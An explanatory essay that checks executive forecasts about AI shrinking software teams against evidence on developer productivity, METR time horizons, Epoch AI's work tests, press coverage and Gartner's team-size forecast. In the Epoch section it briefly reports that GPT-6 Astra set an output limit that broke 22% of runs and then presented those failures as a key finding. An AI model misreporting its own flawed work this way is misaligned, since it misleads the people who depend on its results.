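# Forecasts that AI will shrink software teams, and how to check them against evidence on developer productivity

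## What the forecasts claim and the terms needed to check them

Since 2023, technology executives have predicted that AI will write most code and that companies will therefore need fewer software engineers. Some gave dates that have since passed, so readers can now compare those forecasts with events. The comparison takes care because a forecast about software teams usually combines several claims, and people often treat evidence for one as if it settled the rest.

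In July 2026, Davison (2026) reported in *‘Tiny teams’ the future of software engineering* that Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, expects 60% of organisations to adopt smaller software engineering teams at scale by 2029, up from 15% in 2026. The Gartner analyst Aliyah Camacho also said that AI is raising demand for "more software engineers, not fewer". Both statements can be true because team size, the number of people in one working group, can fall while headcount, the number of engineers a company employs, rises. For example, if a company with 120 engineers in twelve teams of ten hires 30 more and reorganises into thirty teams of five, its team size halves and its headcount rises to 150.

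### From more AI code to fewer engineers

The more common forecast is roughly that AI will write most of our code, so we will need fewer engineers. With its unstated steps spelled out, this forecast contains six claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that tests it | Why the next claim may still fail |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes more of the code | Telemetry, meaning automatic records of tool use and code changes | Developers may spend the time they save on checking and correcting the code |
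| Developers work faster | Experiments that time similar tasks with and without AI | Finished code may wait in a queue for review, testing or release |
| More software gets delivered | Counts of releases, features or accepted changes, with a check on quality | The company may want the extra software and leave its teams as they are |
| Teams get smaller | Records of how many people work in each group | The company may set up more teams |
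| Companies employ fewer engineers | Company headcount, set against an estimate of headcount without AI | Other companies, including new ones, may hire the engineers who leave |
| The occupation shrinks | National figures on employment and vacancies for software developers | |

Confidence should fall with each step in the chain. If each of the five steps from "AI writes more of the code" to "the occupation shrinks" had an 80% chance of following from the one before, all five would hold about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The 80% is only an illustration, but it shows how a forecast can be unlikely overall even when every step sounds plausible.

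The last claims in the chain can also be true even if the earlier ones are false. A company can cut engineers because interest rates have risen, because it hired too many in a boom, or because its managers expect AI to make people faster later. A fall in headcount is therefore weak evidence that AI has made anyone more productive.

### Terms for weighing the evidence

Output per developer is the amount of software delivered divided by the number of developers who made it. The figure means little without a stated measure of delivery. Many studies use the pull request, a proposed change to a shared codebase that colleagues review and then merge (accept) or reject. If five developers merge 40 pull requests in a month, output per developer is eight merged pull requests. One pull request may correct a spelling mistake and another may replace the whole payment system, so the count can double without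 customers getting twice as much.

Every claim about the effect of AI depends on a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without AI. Suppose a company employed 120 engineers two years ago and employs 110 now. If it would have grown to 130 without AI, then AI eliminated 20 jobs. If a weak market would have cut it to 100 anyway, AI may have saved 10. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it.

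The cleanest estimates of how AI affects speed come from randomised trials, experiments in which chance decides which people or tasks get the AI tool. A researcher might flip a coin for each of 200 programming tasks and allow AI only on heads. The two sets of tasks then differ only by luck and by the tool. Without random assignment, results can be distorted by a selection effect, a bias that arises because the people or tasks studied differ from those left out. If the quickest developers are also the first to adopt a new tool, comparing users with non-users will overstate how much the tool speeds up work.

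Chance affects the result of even a good trial, and the confidence interval shows how much. It is the range of effect sizes compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. For example, a trial might estimate that AI cuts working time by 20%, with an interval from a 45% cut to a 5% increase. That result suggests a benefit but does not rule out a small slowdown.

Researchers can't randomly assign AI to the whole software industry, so claims about headcount and the occupation have to rest on weaker comparisons between companies, age groups or periods. This makes it harder to estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without AI.

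### What a software team does besides writing code

Before anyone writes code, someone has to find out what the users need, which is often different from what they asked for, and decide which requests to refuse. Engineers then work out how a new part will fit with old ones, which means reading a lot of other people's code. They review each other's changes, test them, release them and monitor them in use. They deal with outages, patch security holes and move data off systems that are too old to keep. They also train new colleagues and negotiate deadlines with the rest of the company.

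This limits what faster coding can do. Suppose, using invented figures, that a team spends 40 of every 100 hours writing code, and AI halves that. The same work now takes 80 hours, so the team can deliver 25% more in the same time. Even if coding took no time, the other 60 hours would limit the gain to 67%. Those hours would shrink if AI helped with testing and review, or grow if it produced more code than people could comfortably check.

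On Justified Posteriors, a podcast about the economics of AI, one participant argues that much knowledge work is really social coordination, and that AI does not take over that coordination by producing a report or presentation. The participant offers no measurements to support this. The argument probably fits a senior engineer who spends the week settling disputes between departments better than a junior one who works through a list of small fixes.

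### Autocomplete, chat and coding agents

"AI coding tool" has meant three different things since 2021. Autocomplete tools suggest the next few lines as a developer types, and the developer accepts or ignores each suggestion. GitHub Copilot was the first of these to spread widely. Chat tools spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A developer describes a problem to the tool, gets back code or an explanation, and copies the useful parts into the project by hand.

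Coding agents, which came into wide use in 2025, plan, write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input. A developer might describe a bug and leave the agent to search the codebase, edit several files, run the tests, read the error messages, try again and eventually open a pull request. The developer specifies the work and then judges the result.

A study of one generation of tools is therefore weak evidence about the next. Autocomplete mainly saves typing, and chat saves searching and working out problems. An agent can take over all of this work, which shifts developers' effort to instructing it and reviewing what it produces. The share of suggestions that developers accept was a natural measure for autocomplete, but it has no clear meaning for an agent that ran for three hours overnight. Good trials also take months to run and publish. When METR, a non-profit organisation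 that evaluates AI systems, measured how AI affected experienced open-source developers, it tested the tools of early 2025, which were much weaker than those on sale at the end of 2026.

### What the tools can do in late 2026

How much weaker can be put in numbers, because METR also tracks the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Agents then make six attempts at each task. From the results METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success, *p*, on a task that takes a human expert time *t*. In simplified form:

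*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

The number *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the value of *t* at which the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon for 80% success is shorter, and would be a quarter of *h* if *b* were 1.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task at its horizon. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

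In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months and finds that models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The horizon grew more slowly between 2019 and 2025, doubling a little less than twice a year, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

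The exact horizons deserve less trust than the trend. Cotra, who works at METR, cites Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The older task set had too few long tasks to distinguish the strongest models. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's calculations in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

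The same proportional increase in task length can also mean different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

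### Finishing a task and doing a job

METR rejects the inference that models are improving so fast that they may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, though Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes this as a common reading of METR's widely seen chart. The human completion times behind the chart resemble those of a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project, and an employee who knows the codebase may need far less time for the same work. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are also cleaner than most paid work, with complete instructions and a result that a program can score. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their performance drops substantially when METR grades the work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

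The November update included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier had been clearly below it.

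In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) tried to estimate the gap using figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use on their own work. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's measure were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. These multiples are rough because they compare an extrapolation with figures from two companies with different mixes of work, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to noise.

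In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks drawn from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Its graders applied the standard they would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

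The requirements the models missed tended to be the hard ones, so that score does not mean they were 65% of the way to doing the work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models being tested. Hong and colleagues point out that a manager would have rejected or sent back all of these pieces of work, so a person still has to find and fix the mistakes. The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that needed judgment.

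*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports how newer models did on the test a month later. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The benchmarks evidently missed something that mattered to the people who would use the work.

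The result somewhat understates what AI can do because of a selection effect. Hong and colleagues had dropped one task from the test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. If researchers drop every task AI can already do, the test will keep showing failure even when AI can do almost the whole job. One way to avoid this is to list all the tasks in a job before testing any of them. Epoch AI has done this for AI research, with more than sixty tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. Readers can use the list to see which parts of the job a better benchmark score covers.

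The chart is a small example of how a task can be automated while the jobs remain. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. In the newsletter announcing the October results, Mantell and Stewart wrote that Epoch was still growing and listed openings in research, design, product and media.

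## What executives have predicted since 2023

Executives have predicted how much code AI will write, what it will be able to do, and how many engineers companies will need. News reports often conflate these predictions, so the exact words and dates matter.

### How much code AI will write

The best-known forecast comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, on 10 March 2025, Amodei said he expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He said AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months. He did not say whether he meant code at Anthropic, at American technology companies, or worldwide.

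In the same answer, Amodei said programmers would still need to specify what the software should do, make the main design decisions, fit new code to old, and judge whether a design is secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as people had to do those parts. He thought AI would eventually take over "all those little islands" too, but gave no date.

Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, disagreed the next day at the South by Southwest festival. Fore (2025) reported his estimate in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* as "more like 20-30% of the code", with no deadline. IBM's own account of the talk, *AI and quantum computing*, puts the figure closer to 30% and adds that this would not mean 30% fewer coders, because the same people could do more.

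Krishna reasoned that the most productive company tends to gain market share, which lets it offer more products and gain more share. That is a reason to expect a successful company to keep its engineers, but a weaker reason to expect the whole occupation to grow, since companies that lose market share may need fewer engineers.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made a similar forecast in an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code* reports that he expected AI to write most of the code "within 12-18 months". He said this would go beyond autocomplete to an agent that takes a goal, runs tests, finds problems and writes better code than a very good member of the team.

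Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud-computing business, said it was possible that "most developers are not coding" in 24 months, "or some amount of time", in a remark Windows Central quoted in early 2025. He said he couldn't predict the exact date, so nobody can say when the forecast would have failed. It is also about how developers spend their time, so it could come true without any of them losing their jobs.

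Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, made a more definite prediction in February 2026. He expected Claude to be writing all the code at many other companies by the end of the year, according to *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’* (Munis, 2026). Cherny had not edited a line of code by hand since November.

### What AI will be able to do

On 10 January 2025, Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "probably in 2025" Meta and its rivals would have an AI that could be "a sort of mid-level engineer" (Fortune, 2025). A mid-level engineer usually has a few years' experience and can finish ordinary projects without close supervision. Zuckerberg added that the system would be very expensive to run at first.

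He was more careful with investors on 29 January. According to the transcript of Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2025), he predicted that 2025 would be the year when it "becomes possible to build" an agent with the coding and problem-solving abilities of a good mid-level engineer. Later in the call he said he did not expect wide deployment that year, but expected 2025 to prepare for "a much more dramatic change" in 2026 and after. Meta wanted the agent mainly for its own research and development, and he doubted it would become an external product soon.

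Engadget seems a little unfair in taking the April forecast about Meta's code as a sign that Zuckerberg had changed his target since January. A company can have an agent as able as a mid-level engineer while people still write most of its code, perhaps because the agent costs too much to use widely. Zuckerberg had also told investors in January to expect the larger change in 2026.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei went much further than he had in his forecast about code. He said AI might be six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do "end to end", though he introduced this with "I don't know", according to the Forum's transcript. Taken literally, "end to end" covers everything from finding out what users need to dealing with an outage.

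Amodei's evidence was narrower than his claim. He described engineers at Anthropic who no longer write code but edit what the model writes and do "the things around it". Those things are most of what would still have to change for the forecast to come true. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, was more cautious about AI in general at the same session. He thought coding was easier to automate than much of natural science because people can check the output quickly, but he also thought AI still could not come up with the right question.

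In June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a forecast with no deadline. He said AI was then like an intern who could work for a couple of hours, and that "at some point" it would be like an experienced software engineer who could work for a couple of days (Fortune, 2026).

People have often repeated Cherny's claim that coding is "solved" without its qualification. In May 2026 he told the journalist Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, that he meant the kinds of coding he does himself, on fairly new and simple codebases. Some of Anthropic's customers, such as NASA, have very large and complicated codebases, where the model still makes mistakes. He also said that typing code used to take up only about half of his day.

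### How many engineers companies will need

Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, made one of the clearest forecasts about hiring in 20VC's *Marc Benioff, Salesforce Founder* (2024), a podcast episode released on 9 December 2024. "We're not adding any more software engineers next year", Benioff said, because AI had raised the productivity of the engineering teams by more than 30%. Martin (2024) reports in *Salesforce Will Hire No More Software Engineers in 2025, Says Marc Benioff* that he also expected fewer support engineers, another 1,000 to 2,000 salespeople, and a company that would "probably be larger" in five years. Later retellings rarely included these details.

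Benioff put it differently elsewhere in early 2025. On another podcast, he said Salesforce was "seriously debating" whether to hire anybody in engineering that year, according to ITPro's *‘Maybe we aren't going to hire anybody this year’*. But on an earnings call he said, "We're not going to hire any new engineers this year", which TechRadar's *Salesforce CEO says no plans to hire more engineers* quotes.

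"Not adding" engineers is different from hiring none, because engineers leave every year. Benioff later put the number of engineers at Salesforce at about 15,000. If 8% of them left in a year (an invented rate), the company could hire 1,200 replacements without adding engineers, while hiring none would cut the total to 13,800. In January 2026, Benioff said he had kept engineering headcount "mostly flat", which fits "not adding" engineers better than hiring none (ITPro, *‘They’re more productive than ever’*).

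In mid-2025 Amodei said that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could be gone within one to five years, and he stood by this at Davos. The forecast covers office jobs of every kind, so a fall in software jobs alone could not confirm it. About his own company, he said only that he could foresee a time when, at junior and intermediate levels, "we actually need less and not more people". Hassabis expected AI to begin affecting internships and junior jobs in 2026, but thought that new and perhaps more valuable jobs would make up for the losses in the near term.

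Amjad Masad, chief executive of Replit, which sells tools for building software with AI, expects the role of software engineer to disappear "in the fullness of time" (Elliott, 2026, *What AI's Impact on Engineering Tells Us*). Because the forecast has no date, no amount of hiring could refute it.

Other executives, including Krishna, expect demand for engineers to hold up or grow. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the cloud storage company Box, argued that the "last mile" of human work will resist automation. James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, told the same interviewer that technology has become better at automating tasks but not jobs. Platformer's summary gives no number or date for either argument.

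Cherny's position is harder to classify. In February 2026 he predicted that the title "software engineer" would "start to go away" by the end of the year, that "builder" would replace it, and that the change would be painful for many people. But a company can change its engineers' titles without dismissing any of them. That same month, in a remark quoted by Willison (2026), he said Anthropic was still hiring developers because someone has to talk to customers and decide what to build next, and that great engineers are "more important than ever".

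In May he said that many companies would need fewer engineers, because each could do more, and that many others would need far more, because they could now afford to start more products. Overall he predicted "100 times more engineers than there are today". His count includes anyone who writes code or uses agents to write it, such as the designers and product managers on his own team who now do this. If the world has roughly 30 million software developers, a hundredfold increase would mean three billion people. The forecast makes sense only if directing an agent becomes about as common as using a spreadsheet. It implies little about how many people will earn a living as engineers.

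Executives softened several forecasts during 2026. Altman said he was "delighted" to have been wrong about how quickly AI would eliminate entry-level office jobs. Fortune reported in July that Amodei now thought automation might expand the work people do, because it takes over only parts of each job. This was less of a reversal than it looked, since he had made the same point about programmers in March 2025.

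In an August essay, "The Future Is for Everyone", Zuckerberg predicted that "company sizes may shrink" without "fewer jobs overall". He imagines many more companies, each with fewer people and a lot of AI agents, according to TheWrap's *Mark Zuckerberg Says AI May Shrink Companies*. In September, Benioff called the move to AI a "Y2K moment" for engineering and saw a large opportunity for India's technology workers, Nair (2026) reported in *Marc Benioff Highlights India's Role In Salesforce's AI Transformation*. In the late 1990s, companies hired large numbers of programmers, many of them in India, to fix software that could not handle dates after 1999. The comparison suggests more work for engineers, though perhaps only for a few years.

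The table converts the spoken deadlines into calendar dates.

| Speaker and date | Prediction | Deadline | Scope | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of code** | | | | |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Not stated | Council on Foreign Relations |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | Not stated | Council on Foreign Relations |
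| Krishna, March 2025 | AI could write 20–30% of code | None | Not stated | Fore |
| Zuckerberg, April 2025 | AI writes most code | April to October 2026 | Meta | Engadget |
| Garman, by early 2025 | Most developers possibly not coding | About 24 months, not firm | Developers generally | Windows Central |
| Cherny, February 2026 | Claude writes all code | End of 2026 | "Many" other companies | Munis |
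| **Ability** | | | | |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | AI matches a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | Meta and rival AI developers | Fortune |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI might do most or all of an engineer's work | July 2026 to January 2027 | Software engineers generally | World Economic Forum |
| **Jobs and hiring** | | | | |
| Benioff, December 2024 | No added software engineers | End of 2025 | Salesforce | Martin |
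| Amodei, mid-2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go | Mid-2026 to mid-2030 | All office work | World Economic Forum |
| Cherny, February 2026 | "Software engineer" starts to disappear as a title | End of 2026 | Job titles | Munis |
| Cherny, May 2026 | 100 times more people making software | None | Anyone who codes or directs agents | Platformer |
| Zuckerberg, August 2026 | Smaller companies, but not fewer jobs | None | Whole economy | TheWrap |

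The forecasts with the nearest deadlines mostly concern code and ability. Those about the total number of engineering jobs have no deadline at all.

### How a claim about code became a claim about jobs

Press coverage changed Amodei's March 2025 forecast within three days. On 13 March, Fortune published Fore's article under a headline about the leaders of Anthropic, IBM and Meta warning that AI is coming for software developers' jobs. In the first sentence, Fore writes that Amodei's prediction "could kill thousands of jobs in software development", though Amodei had given no figure for jobs. A photo caption also replaced his "may" with a definite claim that AI would be writing all code in a year.

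The article is fairer than its headline. It includes Amodei's point that programmers will still have work to do and reports that Krishna was optimistic about programmers. But anyone who read only the headline would think Krishna had warned of job losses, when he had argued against that conclusion.

To get from code to jobs, Fore would have needed an assumption about how much software companies want. Suppose engineers write *H* lines of code a month and AI writes a share *s* of the total. The total is then:

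*T* = *H* / (1 − *s*)

If AI writes 90% of the code and the engineers write as much as before, the company produces ten times as much code. If the company wants no more code than before, the engineers write a tenth as much. The 90% figure fits both cases. Even in the second, the company could not dismiss nine engineers in ten, since writing code is only part of their job. IBM's account of Krishna's talk wrongly treats a 30% share as 30% more code. If people wrote as much as before, a 30% share would mean 43% more.

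Press reports changed Zuckerberg's remark about a mid-level engineer even faster. The day after the podcast came out, the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune published *Zuckerberg announces Meta plans to replace mid-Level engineers with AIs this year* (2025). Futurism's *Get With the Program* concedes that Zuckerberg did not explicitly say he would replace his staff, then infers it from his other remarks. The inference was a reasonable guess about the long run but a poor guide to 2025. On the January earnings call, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said the company expected its headcount to grow that year, mainly in technical roles.

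Smaller changes in wording can also make a forecast far more extreme. When Fortune looked back at Amodei's jobs forecast in July 2026, it gave the figure as 50% of white-collar jobs and left out "entry-level".

### What the speakers stand to gain

Anthropic earns much of its money from AI that writes code. Amodei said at Davos that its revenue had grown about tenfold a year, reaching roughly $10 billion in 2025, according to the transcript in Gee's *Letters #314/315* (2026). When he predicts that Claude will soon do most of an engineer's work, he gives customers a reason to buy it and investors a reason to value the company highly. Munis noted in February 2026 that the company planned to sell shares to the public that year. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to CEO Interviews' *The making of Anthropic*.

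Benioff's forecast also promoted a Salesforce product. The company sells AI agents under the name Agentforce, which he called the "only thing that really matters today" and credited with part of his own engineers' productivity gain. Some of his other numbers are doubtful. In January 2026 he spoke of "10, 20, 30,000 companies" using Agentforce for their customers, but ITPro pointed out that the official figure was just over 12,000. According to Cloud Wars, early in 2025 he quoted his head of engineering as saying that Salesforce had "tens of thousands of engineers". A year later he put the number at about 15,000. His claim of a 30% productivity gain warrants the same caution until someone explains how Salesforce measured it.

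A freeze might also have made sense without AI. The same head of engineering said that the engineering staff had doubled in five years. In January 2023, when Salesforce cut about 10% of its workforce, Benioff told employees that "we hired too many people" during the pandemic. An executive who wants to stop hiring may prefer to credit AI, which sounds like progress, rather than admit earlier mistakes. Benioff's statements don't show whether he did this.

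Meta has to justify its spending to shareholders, who are more likely to accept it if they expect AI to do valuable work soon. The company planned capital expenditure of $60–65 billion for 2025. *Meta beats on Q4 revenue* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Meta raised the figure to up to $135 billion for 2026, and that Zuckerberg predicted a "major AI acceleration" when the company announced it.

Reassuring forecasts can serve a company's interests too. IBM has a large consulting business that sells the work of its programmers, so Krishna has a reason to say that programmers will remain valuable. AI companies also face public hostility. When the moderator at Davos asked about a popular backlash, Hassabis said there was "definitely a risk" and that people's fears about their jobs were reasonable. A chief executive who promises plenty of jobs may calm some of those fears, so the gentler forecasts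 of 2026 may also serve the companies' interests.

### What they know that outsiders do not

Executives at AI companies can see unreleased models, customer usage records, and their own hiring plans. Cherny said in May 2026 that Claude Code had written all of its own code for more than six months. Nobody outside Anthropic could have observed this at the time, and it is evidence that AI can write all the code for at least one commercial product.

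Insiders have the clearest view of the places where AI works best. Cherny said that when he gave a talk to founders at Y Combinator, a programme that funds new companies, he asked who had AI write all their code. Half of a couple of hundred people raised their hands, and only one person said that AI wrote none of it. But the audience was heavily skewed towards tiny companies with new code and founders who like new tools. Engineers at a bank with a thirty-year-old payment system would probably have answered differently.

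Executives also control some of what they predict. Benioff decides how many engineers Salesforce hires, so his forecast for 2025 was partly a plan. That made it a better guide to Salesforce's hiring than an outsider's guess. But because he could keep headcount flat whether or not his engineers had become 30% more productive, the forecast was weaker evidence about AI.

### Why an interest does not make a forecast false

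People who sell umbrellas are sometimes right that it will rain. An interest matters because the speaker might have made the same forecast even if it were false, and this can be put in numbers. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a forecast is right after someone makes it:

odds after = odds before × (chance of making the forecast if it is right ÷ chance of making it if it is wrong)

Suppose a reader gives a forecast a 20% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 4. A company that sells coding agents might be 90% likely to make that forecast if the forecast is right and 75% likely if it is wrong. The ratio of those chances is 1.2, so the reader's estimate should rise only to about 23%. For an independent analyst, the chances might be 60% and 15%. That ratio is 4, so the estimate should rise to 50%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a forecast from someone with a stake in it should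 barely change a reader's estimate and is no reason to believe the opposite.

Any evidence the speaker offers should be judged on its own merits. If Anthropic publishes records of who wrote its code, outsiders can check them, whatever the company stands to gain. Statements that go against a speaker's interest also deserve more weight. Cherny's admission that the model still makes mistakes in customers' largest codebases makes his product look worse, and he is better placed to know than almost anyone outside Anthropic.

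## Turning a prediction into a test

Testing a forecast requires deciding which results would show that it was wrong. The natural order is to record the forecast's exact words, settle which companies or people it covers, choose a measure and its starting value, set a threshold and a date, name the data source, and state the counterfactual. Together these make up a resolution criterion, a rule for deciding whether a prediction came true. The writer has to finish the rule before looking at any results.

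Gartner's forecast about smaller teams is a useful practice case. It includes a percentage, a starting value and a year, which is more than most executives have offered, but nobody could score it as written.

### The exact words

On 7 July 2026, Gartner (2026) forecast that the share of organisations with smaller software engineering teams "at scale" will rise from 15% to 60% by 2029. Trade publications soon changed the wording. CIO Dive wrote that 60% of organisations "said they will adopt" smaller teams, which presents the forecast as a survey of companies' plans. Channel Dive left out "at scale", so a company with a single small team could count. ITPro's headline, *Nearly two-thirds of enterprises could reduce software engineering teams by 2029*, replaced "will" with "could". Many readers will also take "reduce teams" to mean fewer engineers, although the article explains that Gartner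 does not expect this.

Gartner seems to have made a similar forecast with different numbers. *AI-Native Development Platforms*, a page on an unofficial prediction tracker, gives it as 80% of organisations turning large engineering teams into smaller, AI-augmented ones by 2030. That version covers only large teams and allows one more year. Anyone scoring Gartner should treat the two as separate forecasts, because otherwise they could easily pick whichever came closer.

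### Which organisations, and how small

"Organizations" in Gartner's forecast could mean every company with a software team, only large companies, or only Gartner's clients. Each organisation counts once, whatever its size. Suppose 60 companies with 20 engineers each move to smaller teams, and 40 companies with 2,000 engineers each change nothing. The forecast would come true, but the change would affect only 1,200 of 81,200 engineers, or 1.5%.

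The criterion also has to specify which roles count as part of a team, because a company that moves its designers into its engineering teams makes those teams larger without hiring anybody. Gartner's "tiny team" includes a product manager, a designer and at least one engineer used to working with AI.

Gartner has not defined "smaller" either. In the press release, Camacho said today's tiny teams have four or five people, with some as small as two or three. She told ITPro that ordinary small teams have five to eight people, and that for some companies "a meaningful reduction in size is down to six". A team of five could therefore be ordinary or tiny. Cutting teams from eight people to six is a 25% reduction, but cutting them from seven to six is only 14%, which could happen if a few people left and nobody replaced them.

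"At scale" matters even more. In the 1980s many companies bought computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools to help draw up designs and generate code. *The Benefits of CASE* (Jones, 1991) surveyed 75 organisations and found that 88% of respondents used CASE, but for only 27% of their development work. It also cites an American survey of 300 organisations, in which 80% used the tools, but for just 10% of the work. A forecast that most organisations would adopt CASE would have been correct in that survey, even though nine-tenths of the work was done without it.

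Gartner does not explain how it arrived at the 15% figure, or how far back it looked to decide that a company's teams had become smaller. If Gartner asked managers for their impressions in 2026 and researchers use staff records in 2029, some of the difference between the two figures would come from the change of method. For example, if staff records would have given 35% in 2026, a rise to 60% would be an increase of 25 percentage points rather than 45.

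### The date, the data and the counterfactual

"By 2029" can mean before 2029 begins or before it ends. If the share rose steadily from 15% in July 2026 to 60% at the end of December 2029, it would be about 47% on 1 January 2029, so the forecast would fail on the first reading and succeed on the second.

The choice of data can also determine the result. If Gartner surveys managers and replying is optional, those who have just reorganised their departments may be more likely to reply, which is a selection effect. Staff records are better, because most companies already list who works in which team. Someone other than Gartner should check them, so that Gartner isn't judging its own forecast.

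The hardest part is estimating how much teams would have shrunk without AI. Companies wanted small teams long before AI could write code. Amazon popularised the "two-pizza team", one that two pizzas can feed, in the 2000s. Some companies will shrink their teams by 2029 because of budget cuts, and others because Gartner advised them to, so Gartner's forecast can help bring about the result it predicts.

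Teams could shrink for reasons other than AI. To estimate AI's effect, researchers could compare companies that introduced coding agents early with similar companies that introduced them late. If teams shrank in 50% of the early group and 40% of the late group, the estimated effect of early adoption would be ten percentage points. The other 40 percentage points would need another explanation, unless the late group had also been using AI long enough to change its teams.

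### A version that could fail

The table fills the gaps with definite choices.

| Step | Gartner's forecast | A version that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Population | "Organizations" | 400 companies, drawn at random from American and European companies that had at least 50 software engineers on 30 June 2026 and already had engineering teams at the end of 2022 |
| Measure of "smaller" | Not defined | The average team has at least 25% fewer people than on 31 December 2022, counting everyone who spends at least half their time in it |
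| Measure of "at scale" | Not defined | At least half of the company's engineers work in teams of six or fewer |
| Baseline | 15%, no method given | The share of the 400 companies that met both conditions on 30 June 2026 |
| Threshold and date | 60% "by 2029" | At least 60% of the 400 companies meet both conditions on 31 December 2029 |
| Data | Not stated | Staff records, checked by researchers independent of Gartner |
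| Counterfactual | Not stated | Changes in similar companies that introduced coding agents late |

Under this rule, the forecast fails if 55% of the companies qualify, even though that would be a large change. A sample of 400 has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the rule should state in advance that the sample figure decides the result. Gartner might reasonably object to the 25% or the limit of six people, but it should do so before anyone collects the data.

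Researchers also have to choose the companies in 2026 and follow all of them. If they waited until 2029 and sampled companies that still had 50 engineers, they would miss companies that had cut from 60 engineers to 30, which matter most to anyone worried about jobs.

The forecast could still come true even if headcount grows, which Gartner expects. Camacho told Channel Dive that three-quarters of software engineering leaders expect their headcount to hold steady or rise. She argues that demand for software will grow faster than AI raises efficiency.

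Her comments to ITPro fit less well with this. She said the number of teams "may actually stay the same, or may increase". But if teams shrink by 25% and their number stays the same, headcount falls by 25%. A company would need a third more teams to keep all its engineers.

A forecast about headcount therefore needs its own rule. It could count as correct if the same 400 companies together employ at least 10% fewer software engineers on 31 December 2029 than on 30 June 2026. Many people mean something close to this when they say AI will shrink software teams. Gartner's reasoning implies that this forecast will prove false.

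### Fixing the rule before the results

People who write the rule for judging a forecast after seeing the results can usually find a definition that suits them, even if they don't mean to. Suppose the forecast is false, but there are six reasonable definitions of "smaller", and each has a 20% chance of making it look true. If those chances were independent, someone who tried all six would have a 74% chance of finding at least one that worked (1 − 0.8^6 ≈ 0.74). Real definitions overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 20%. A critic could likewise pick a definition that makes the forecast look false.

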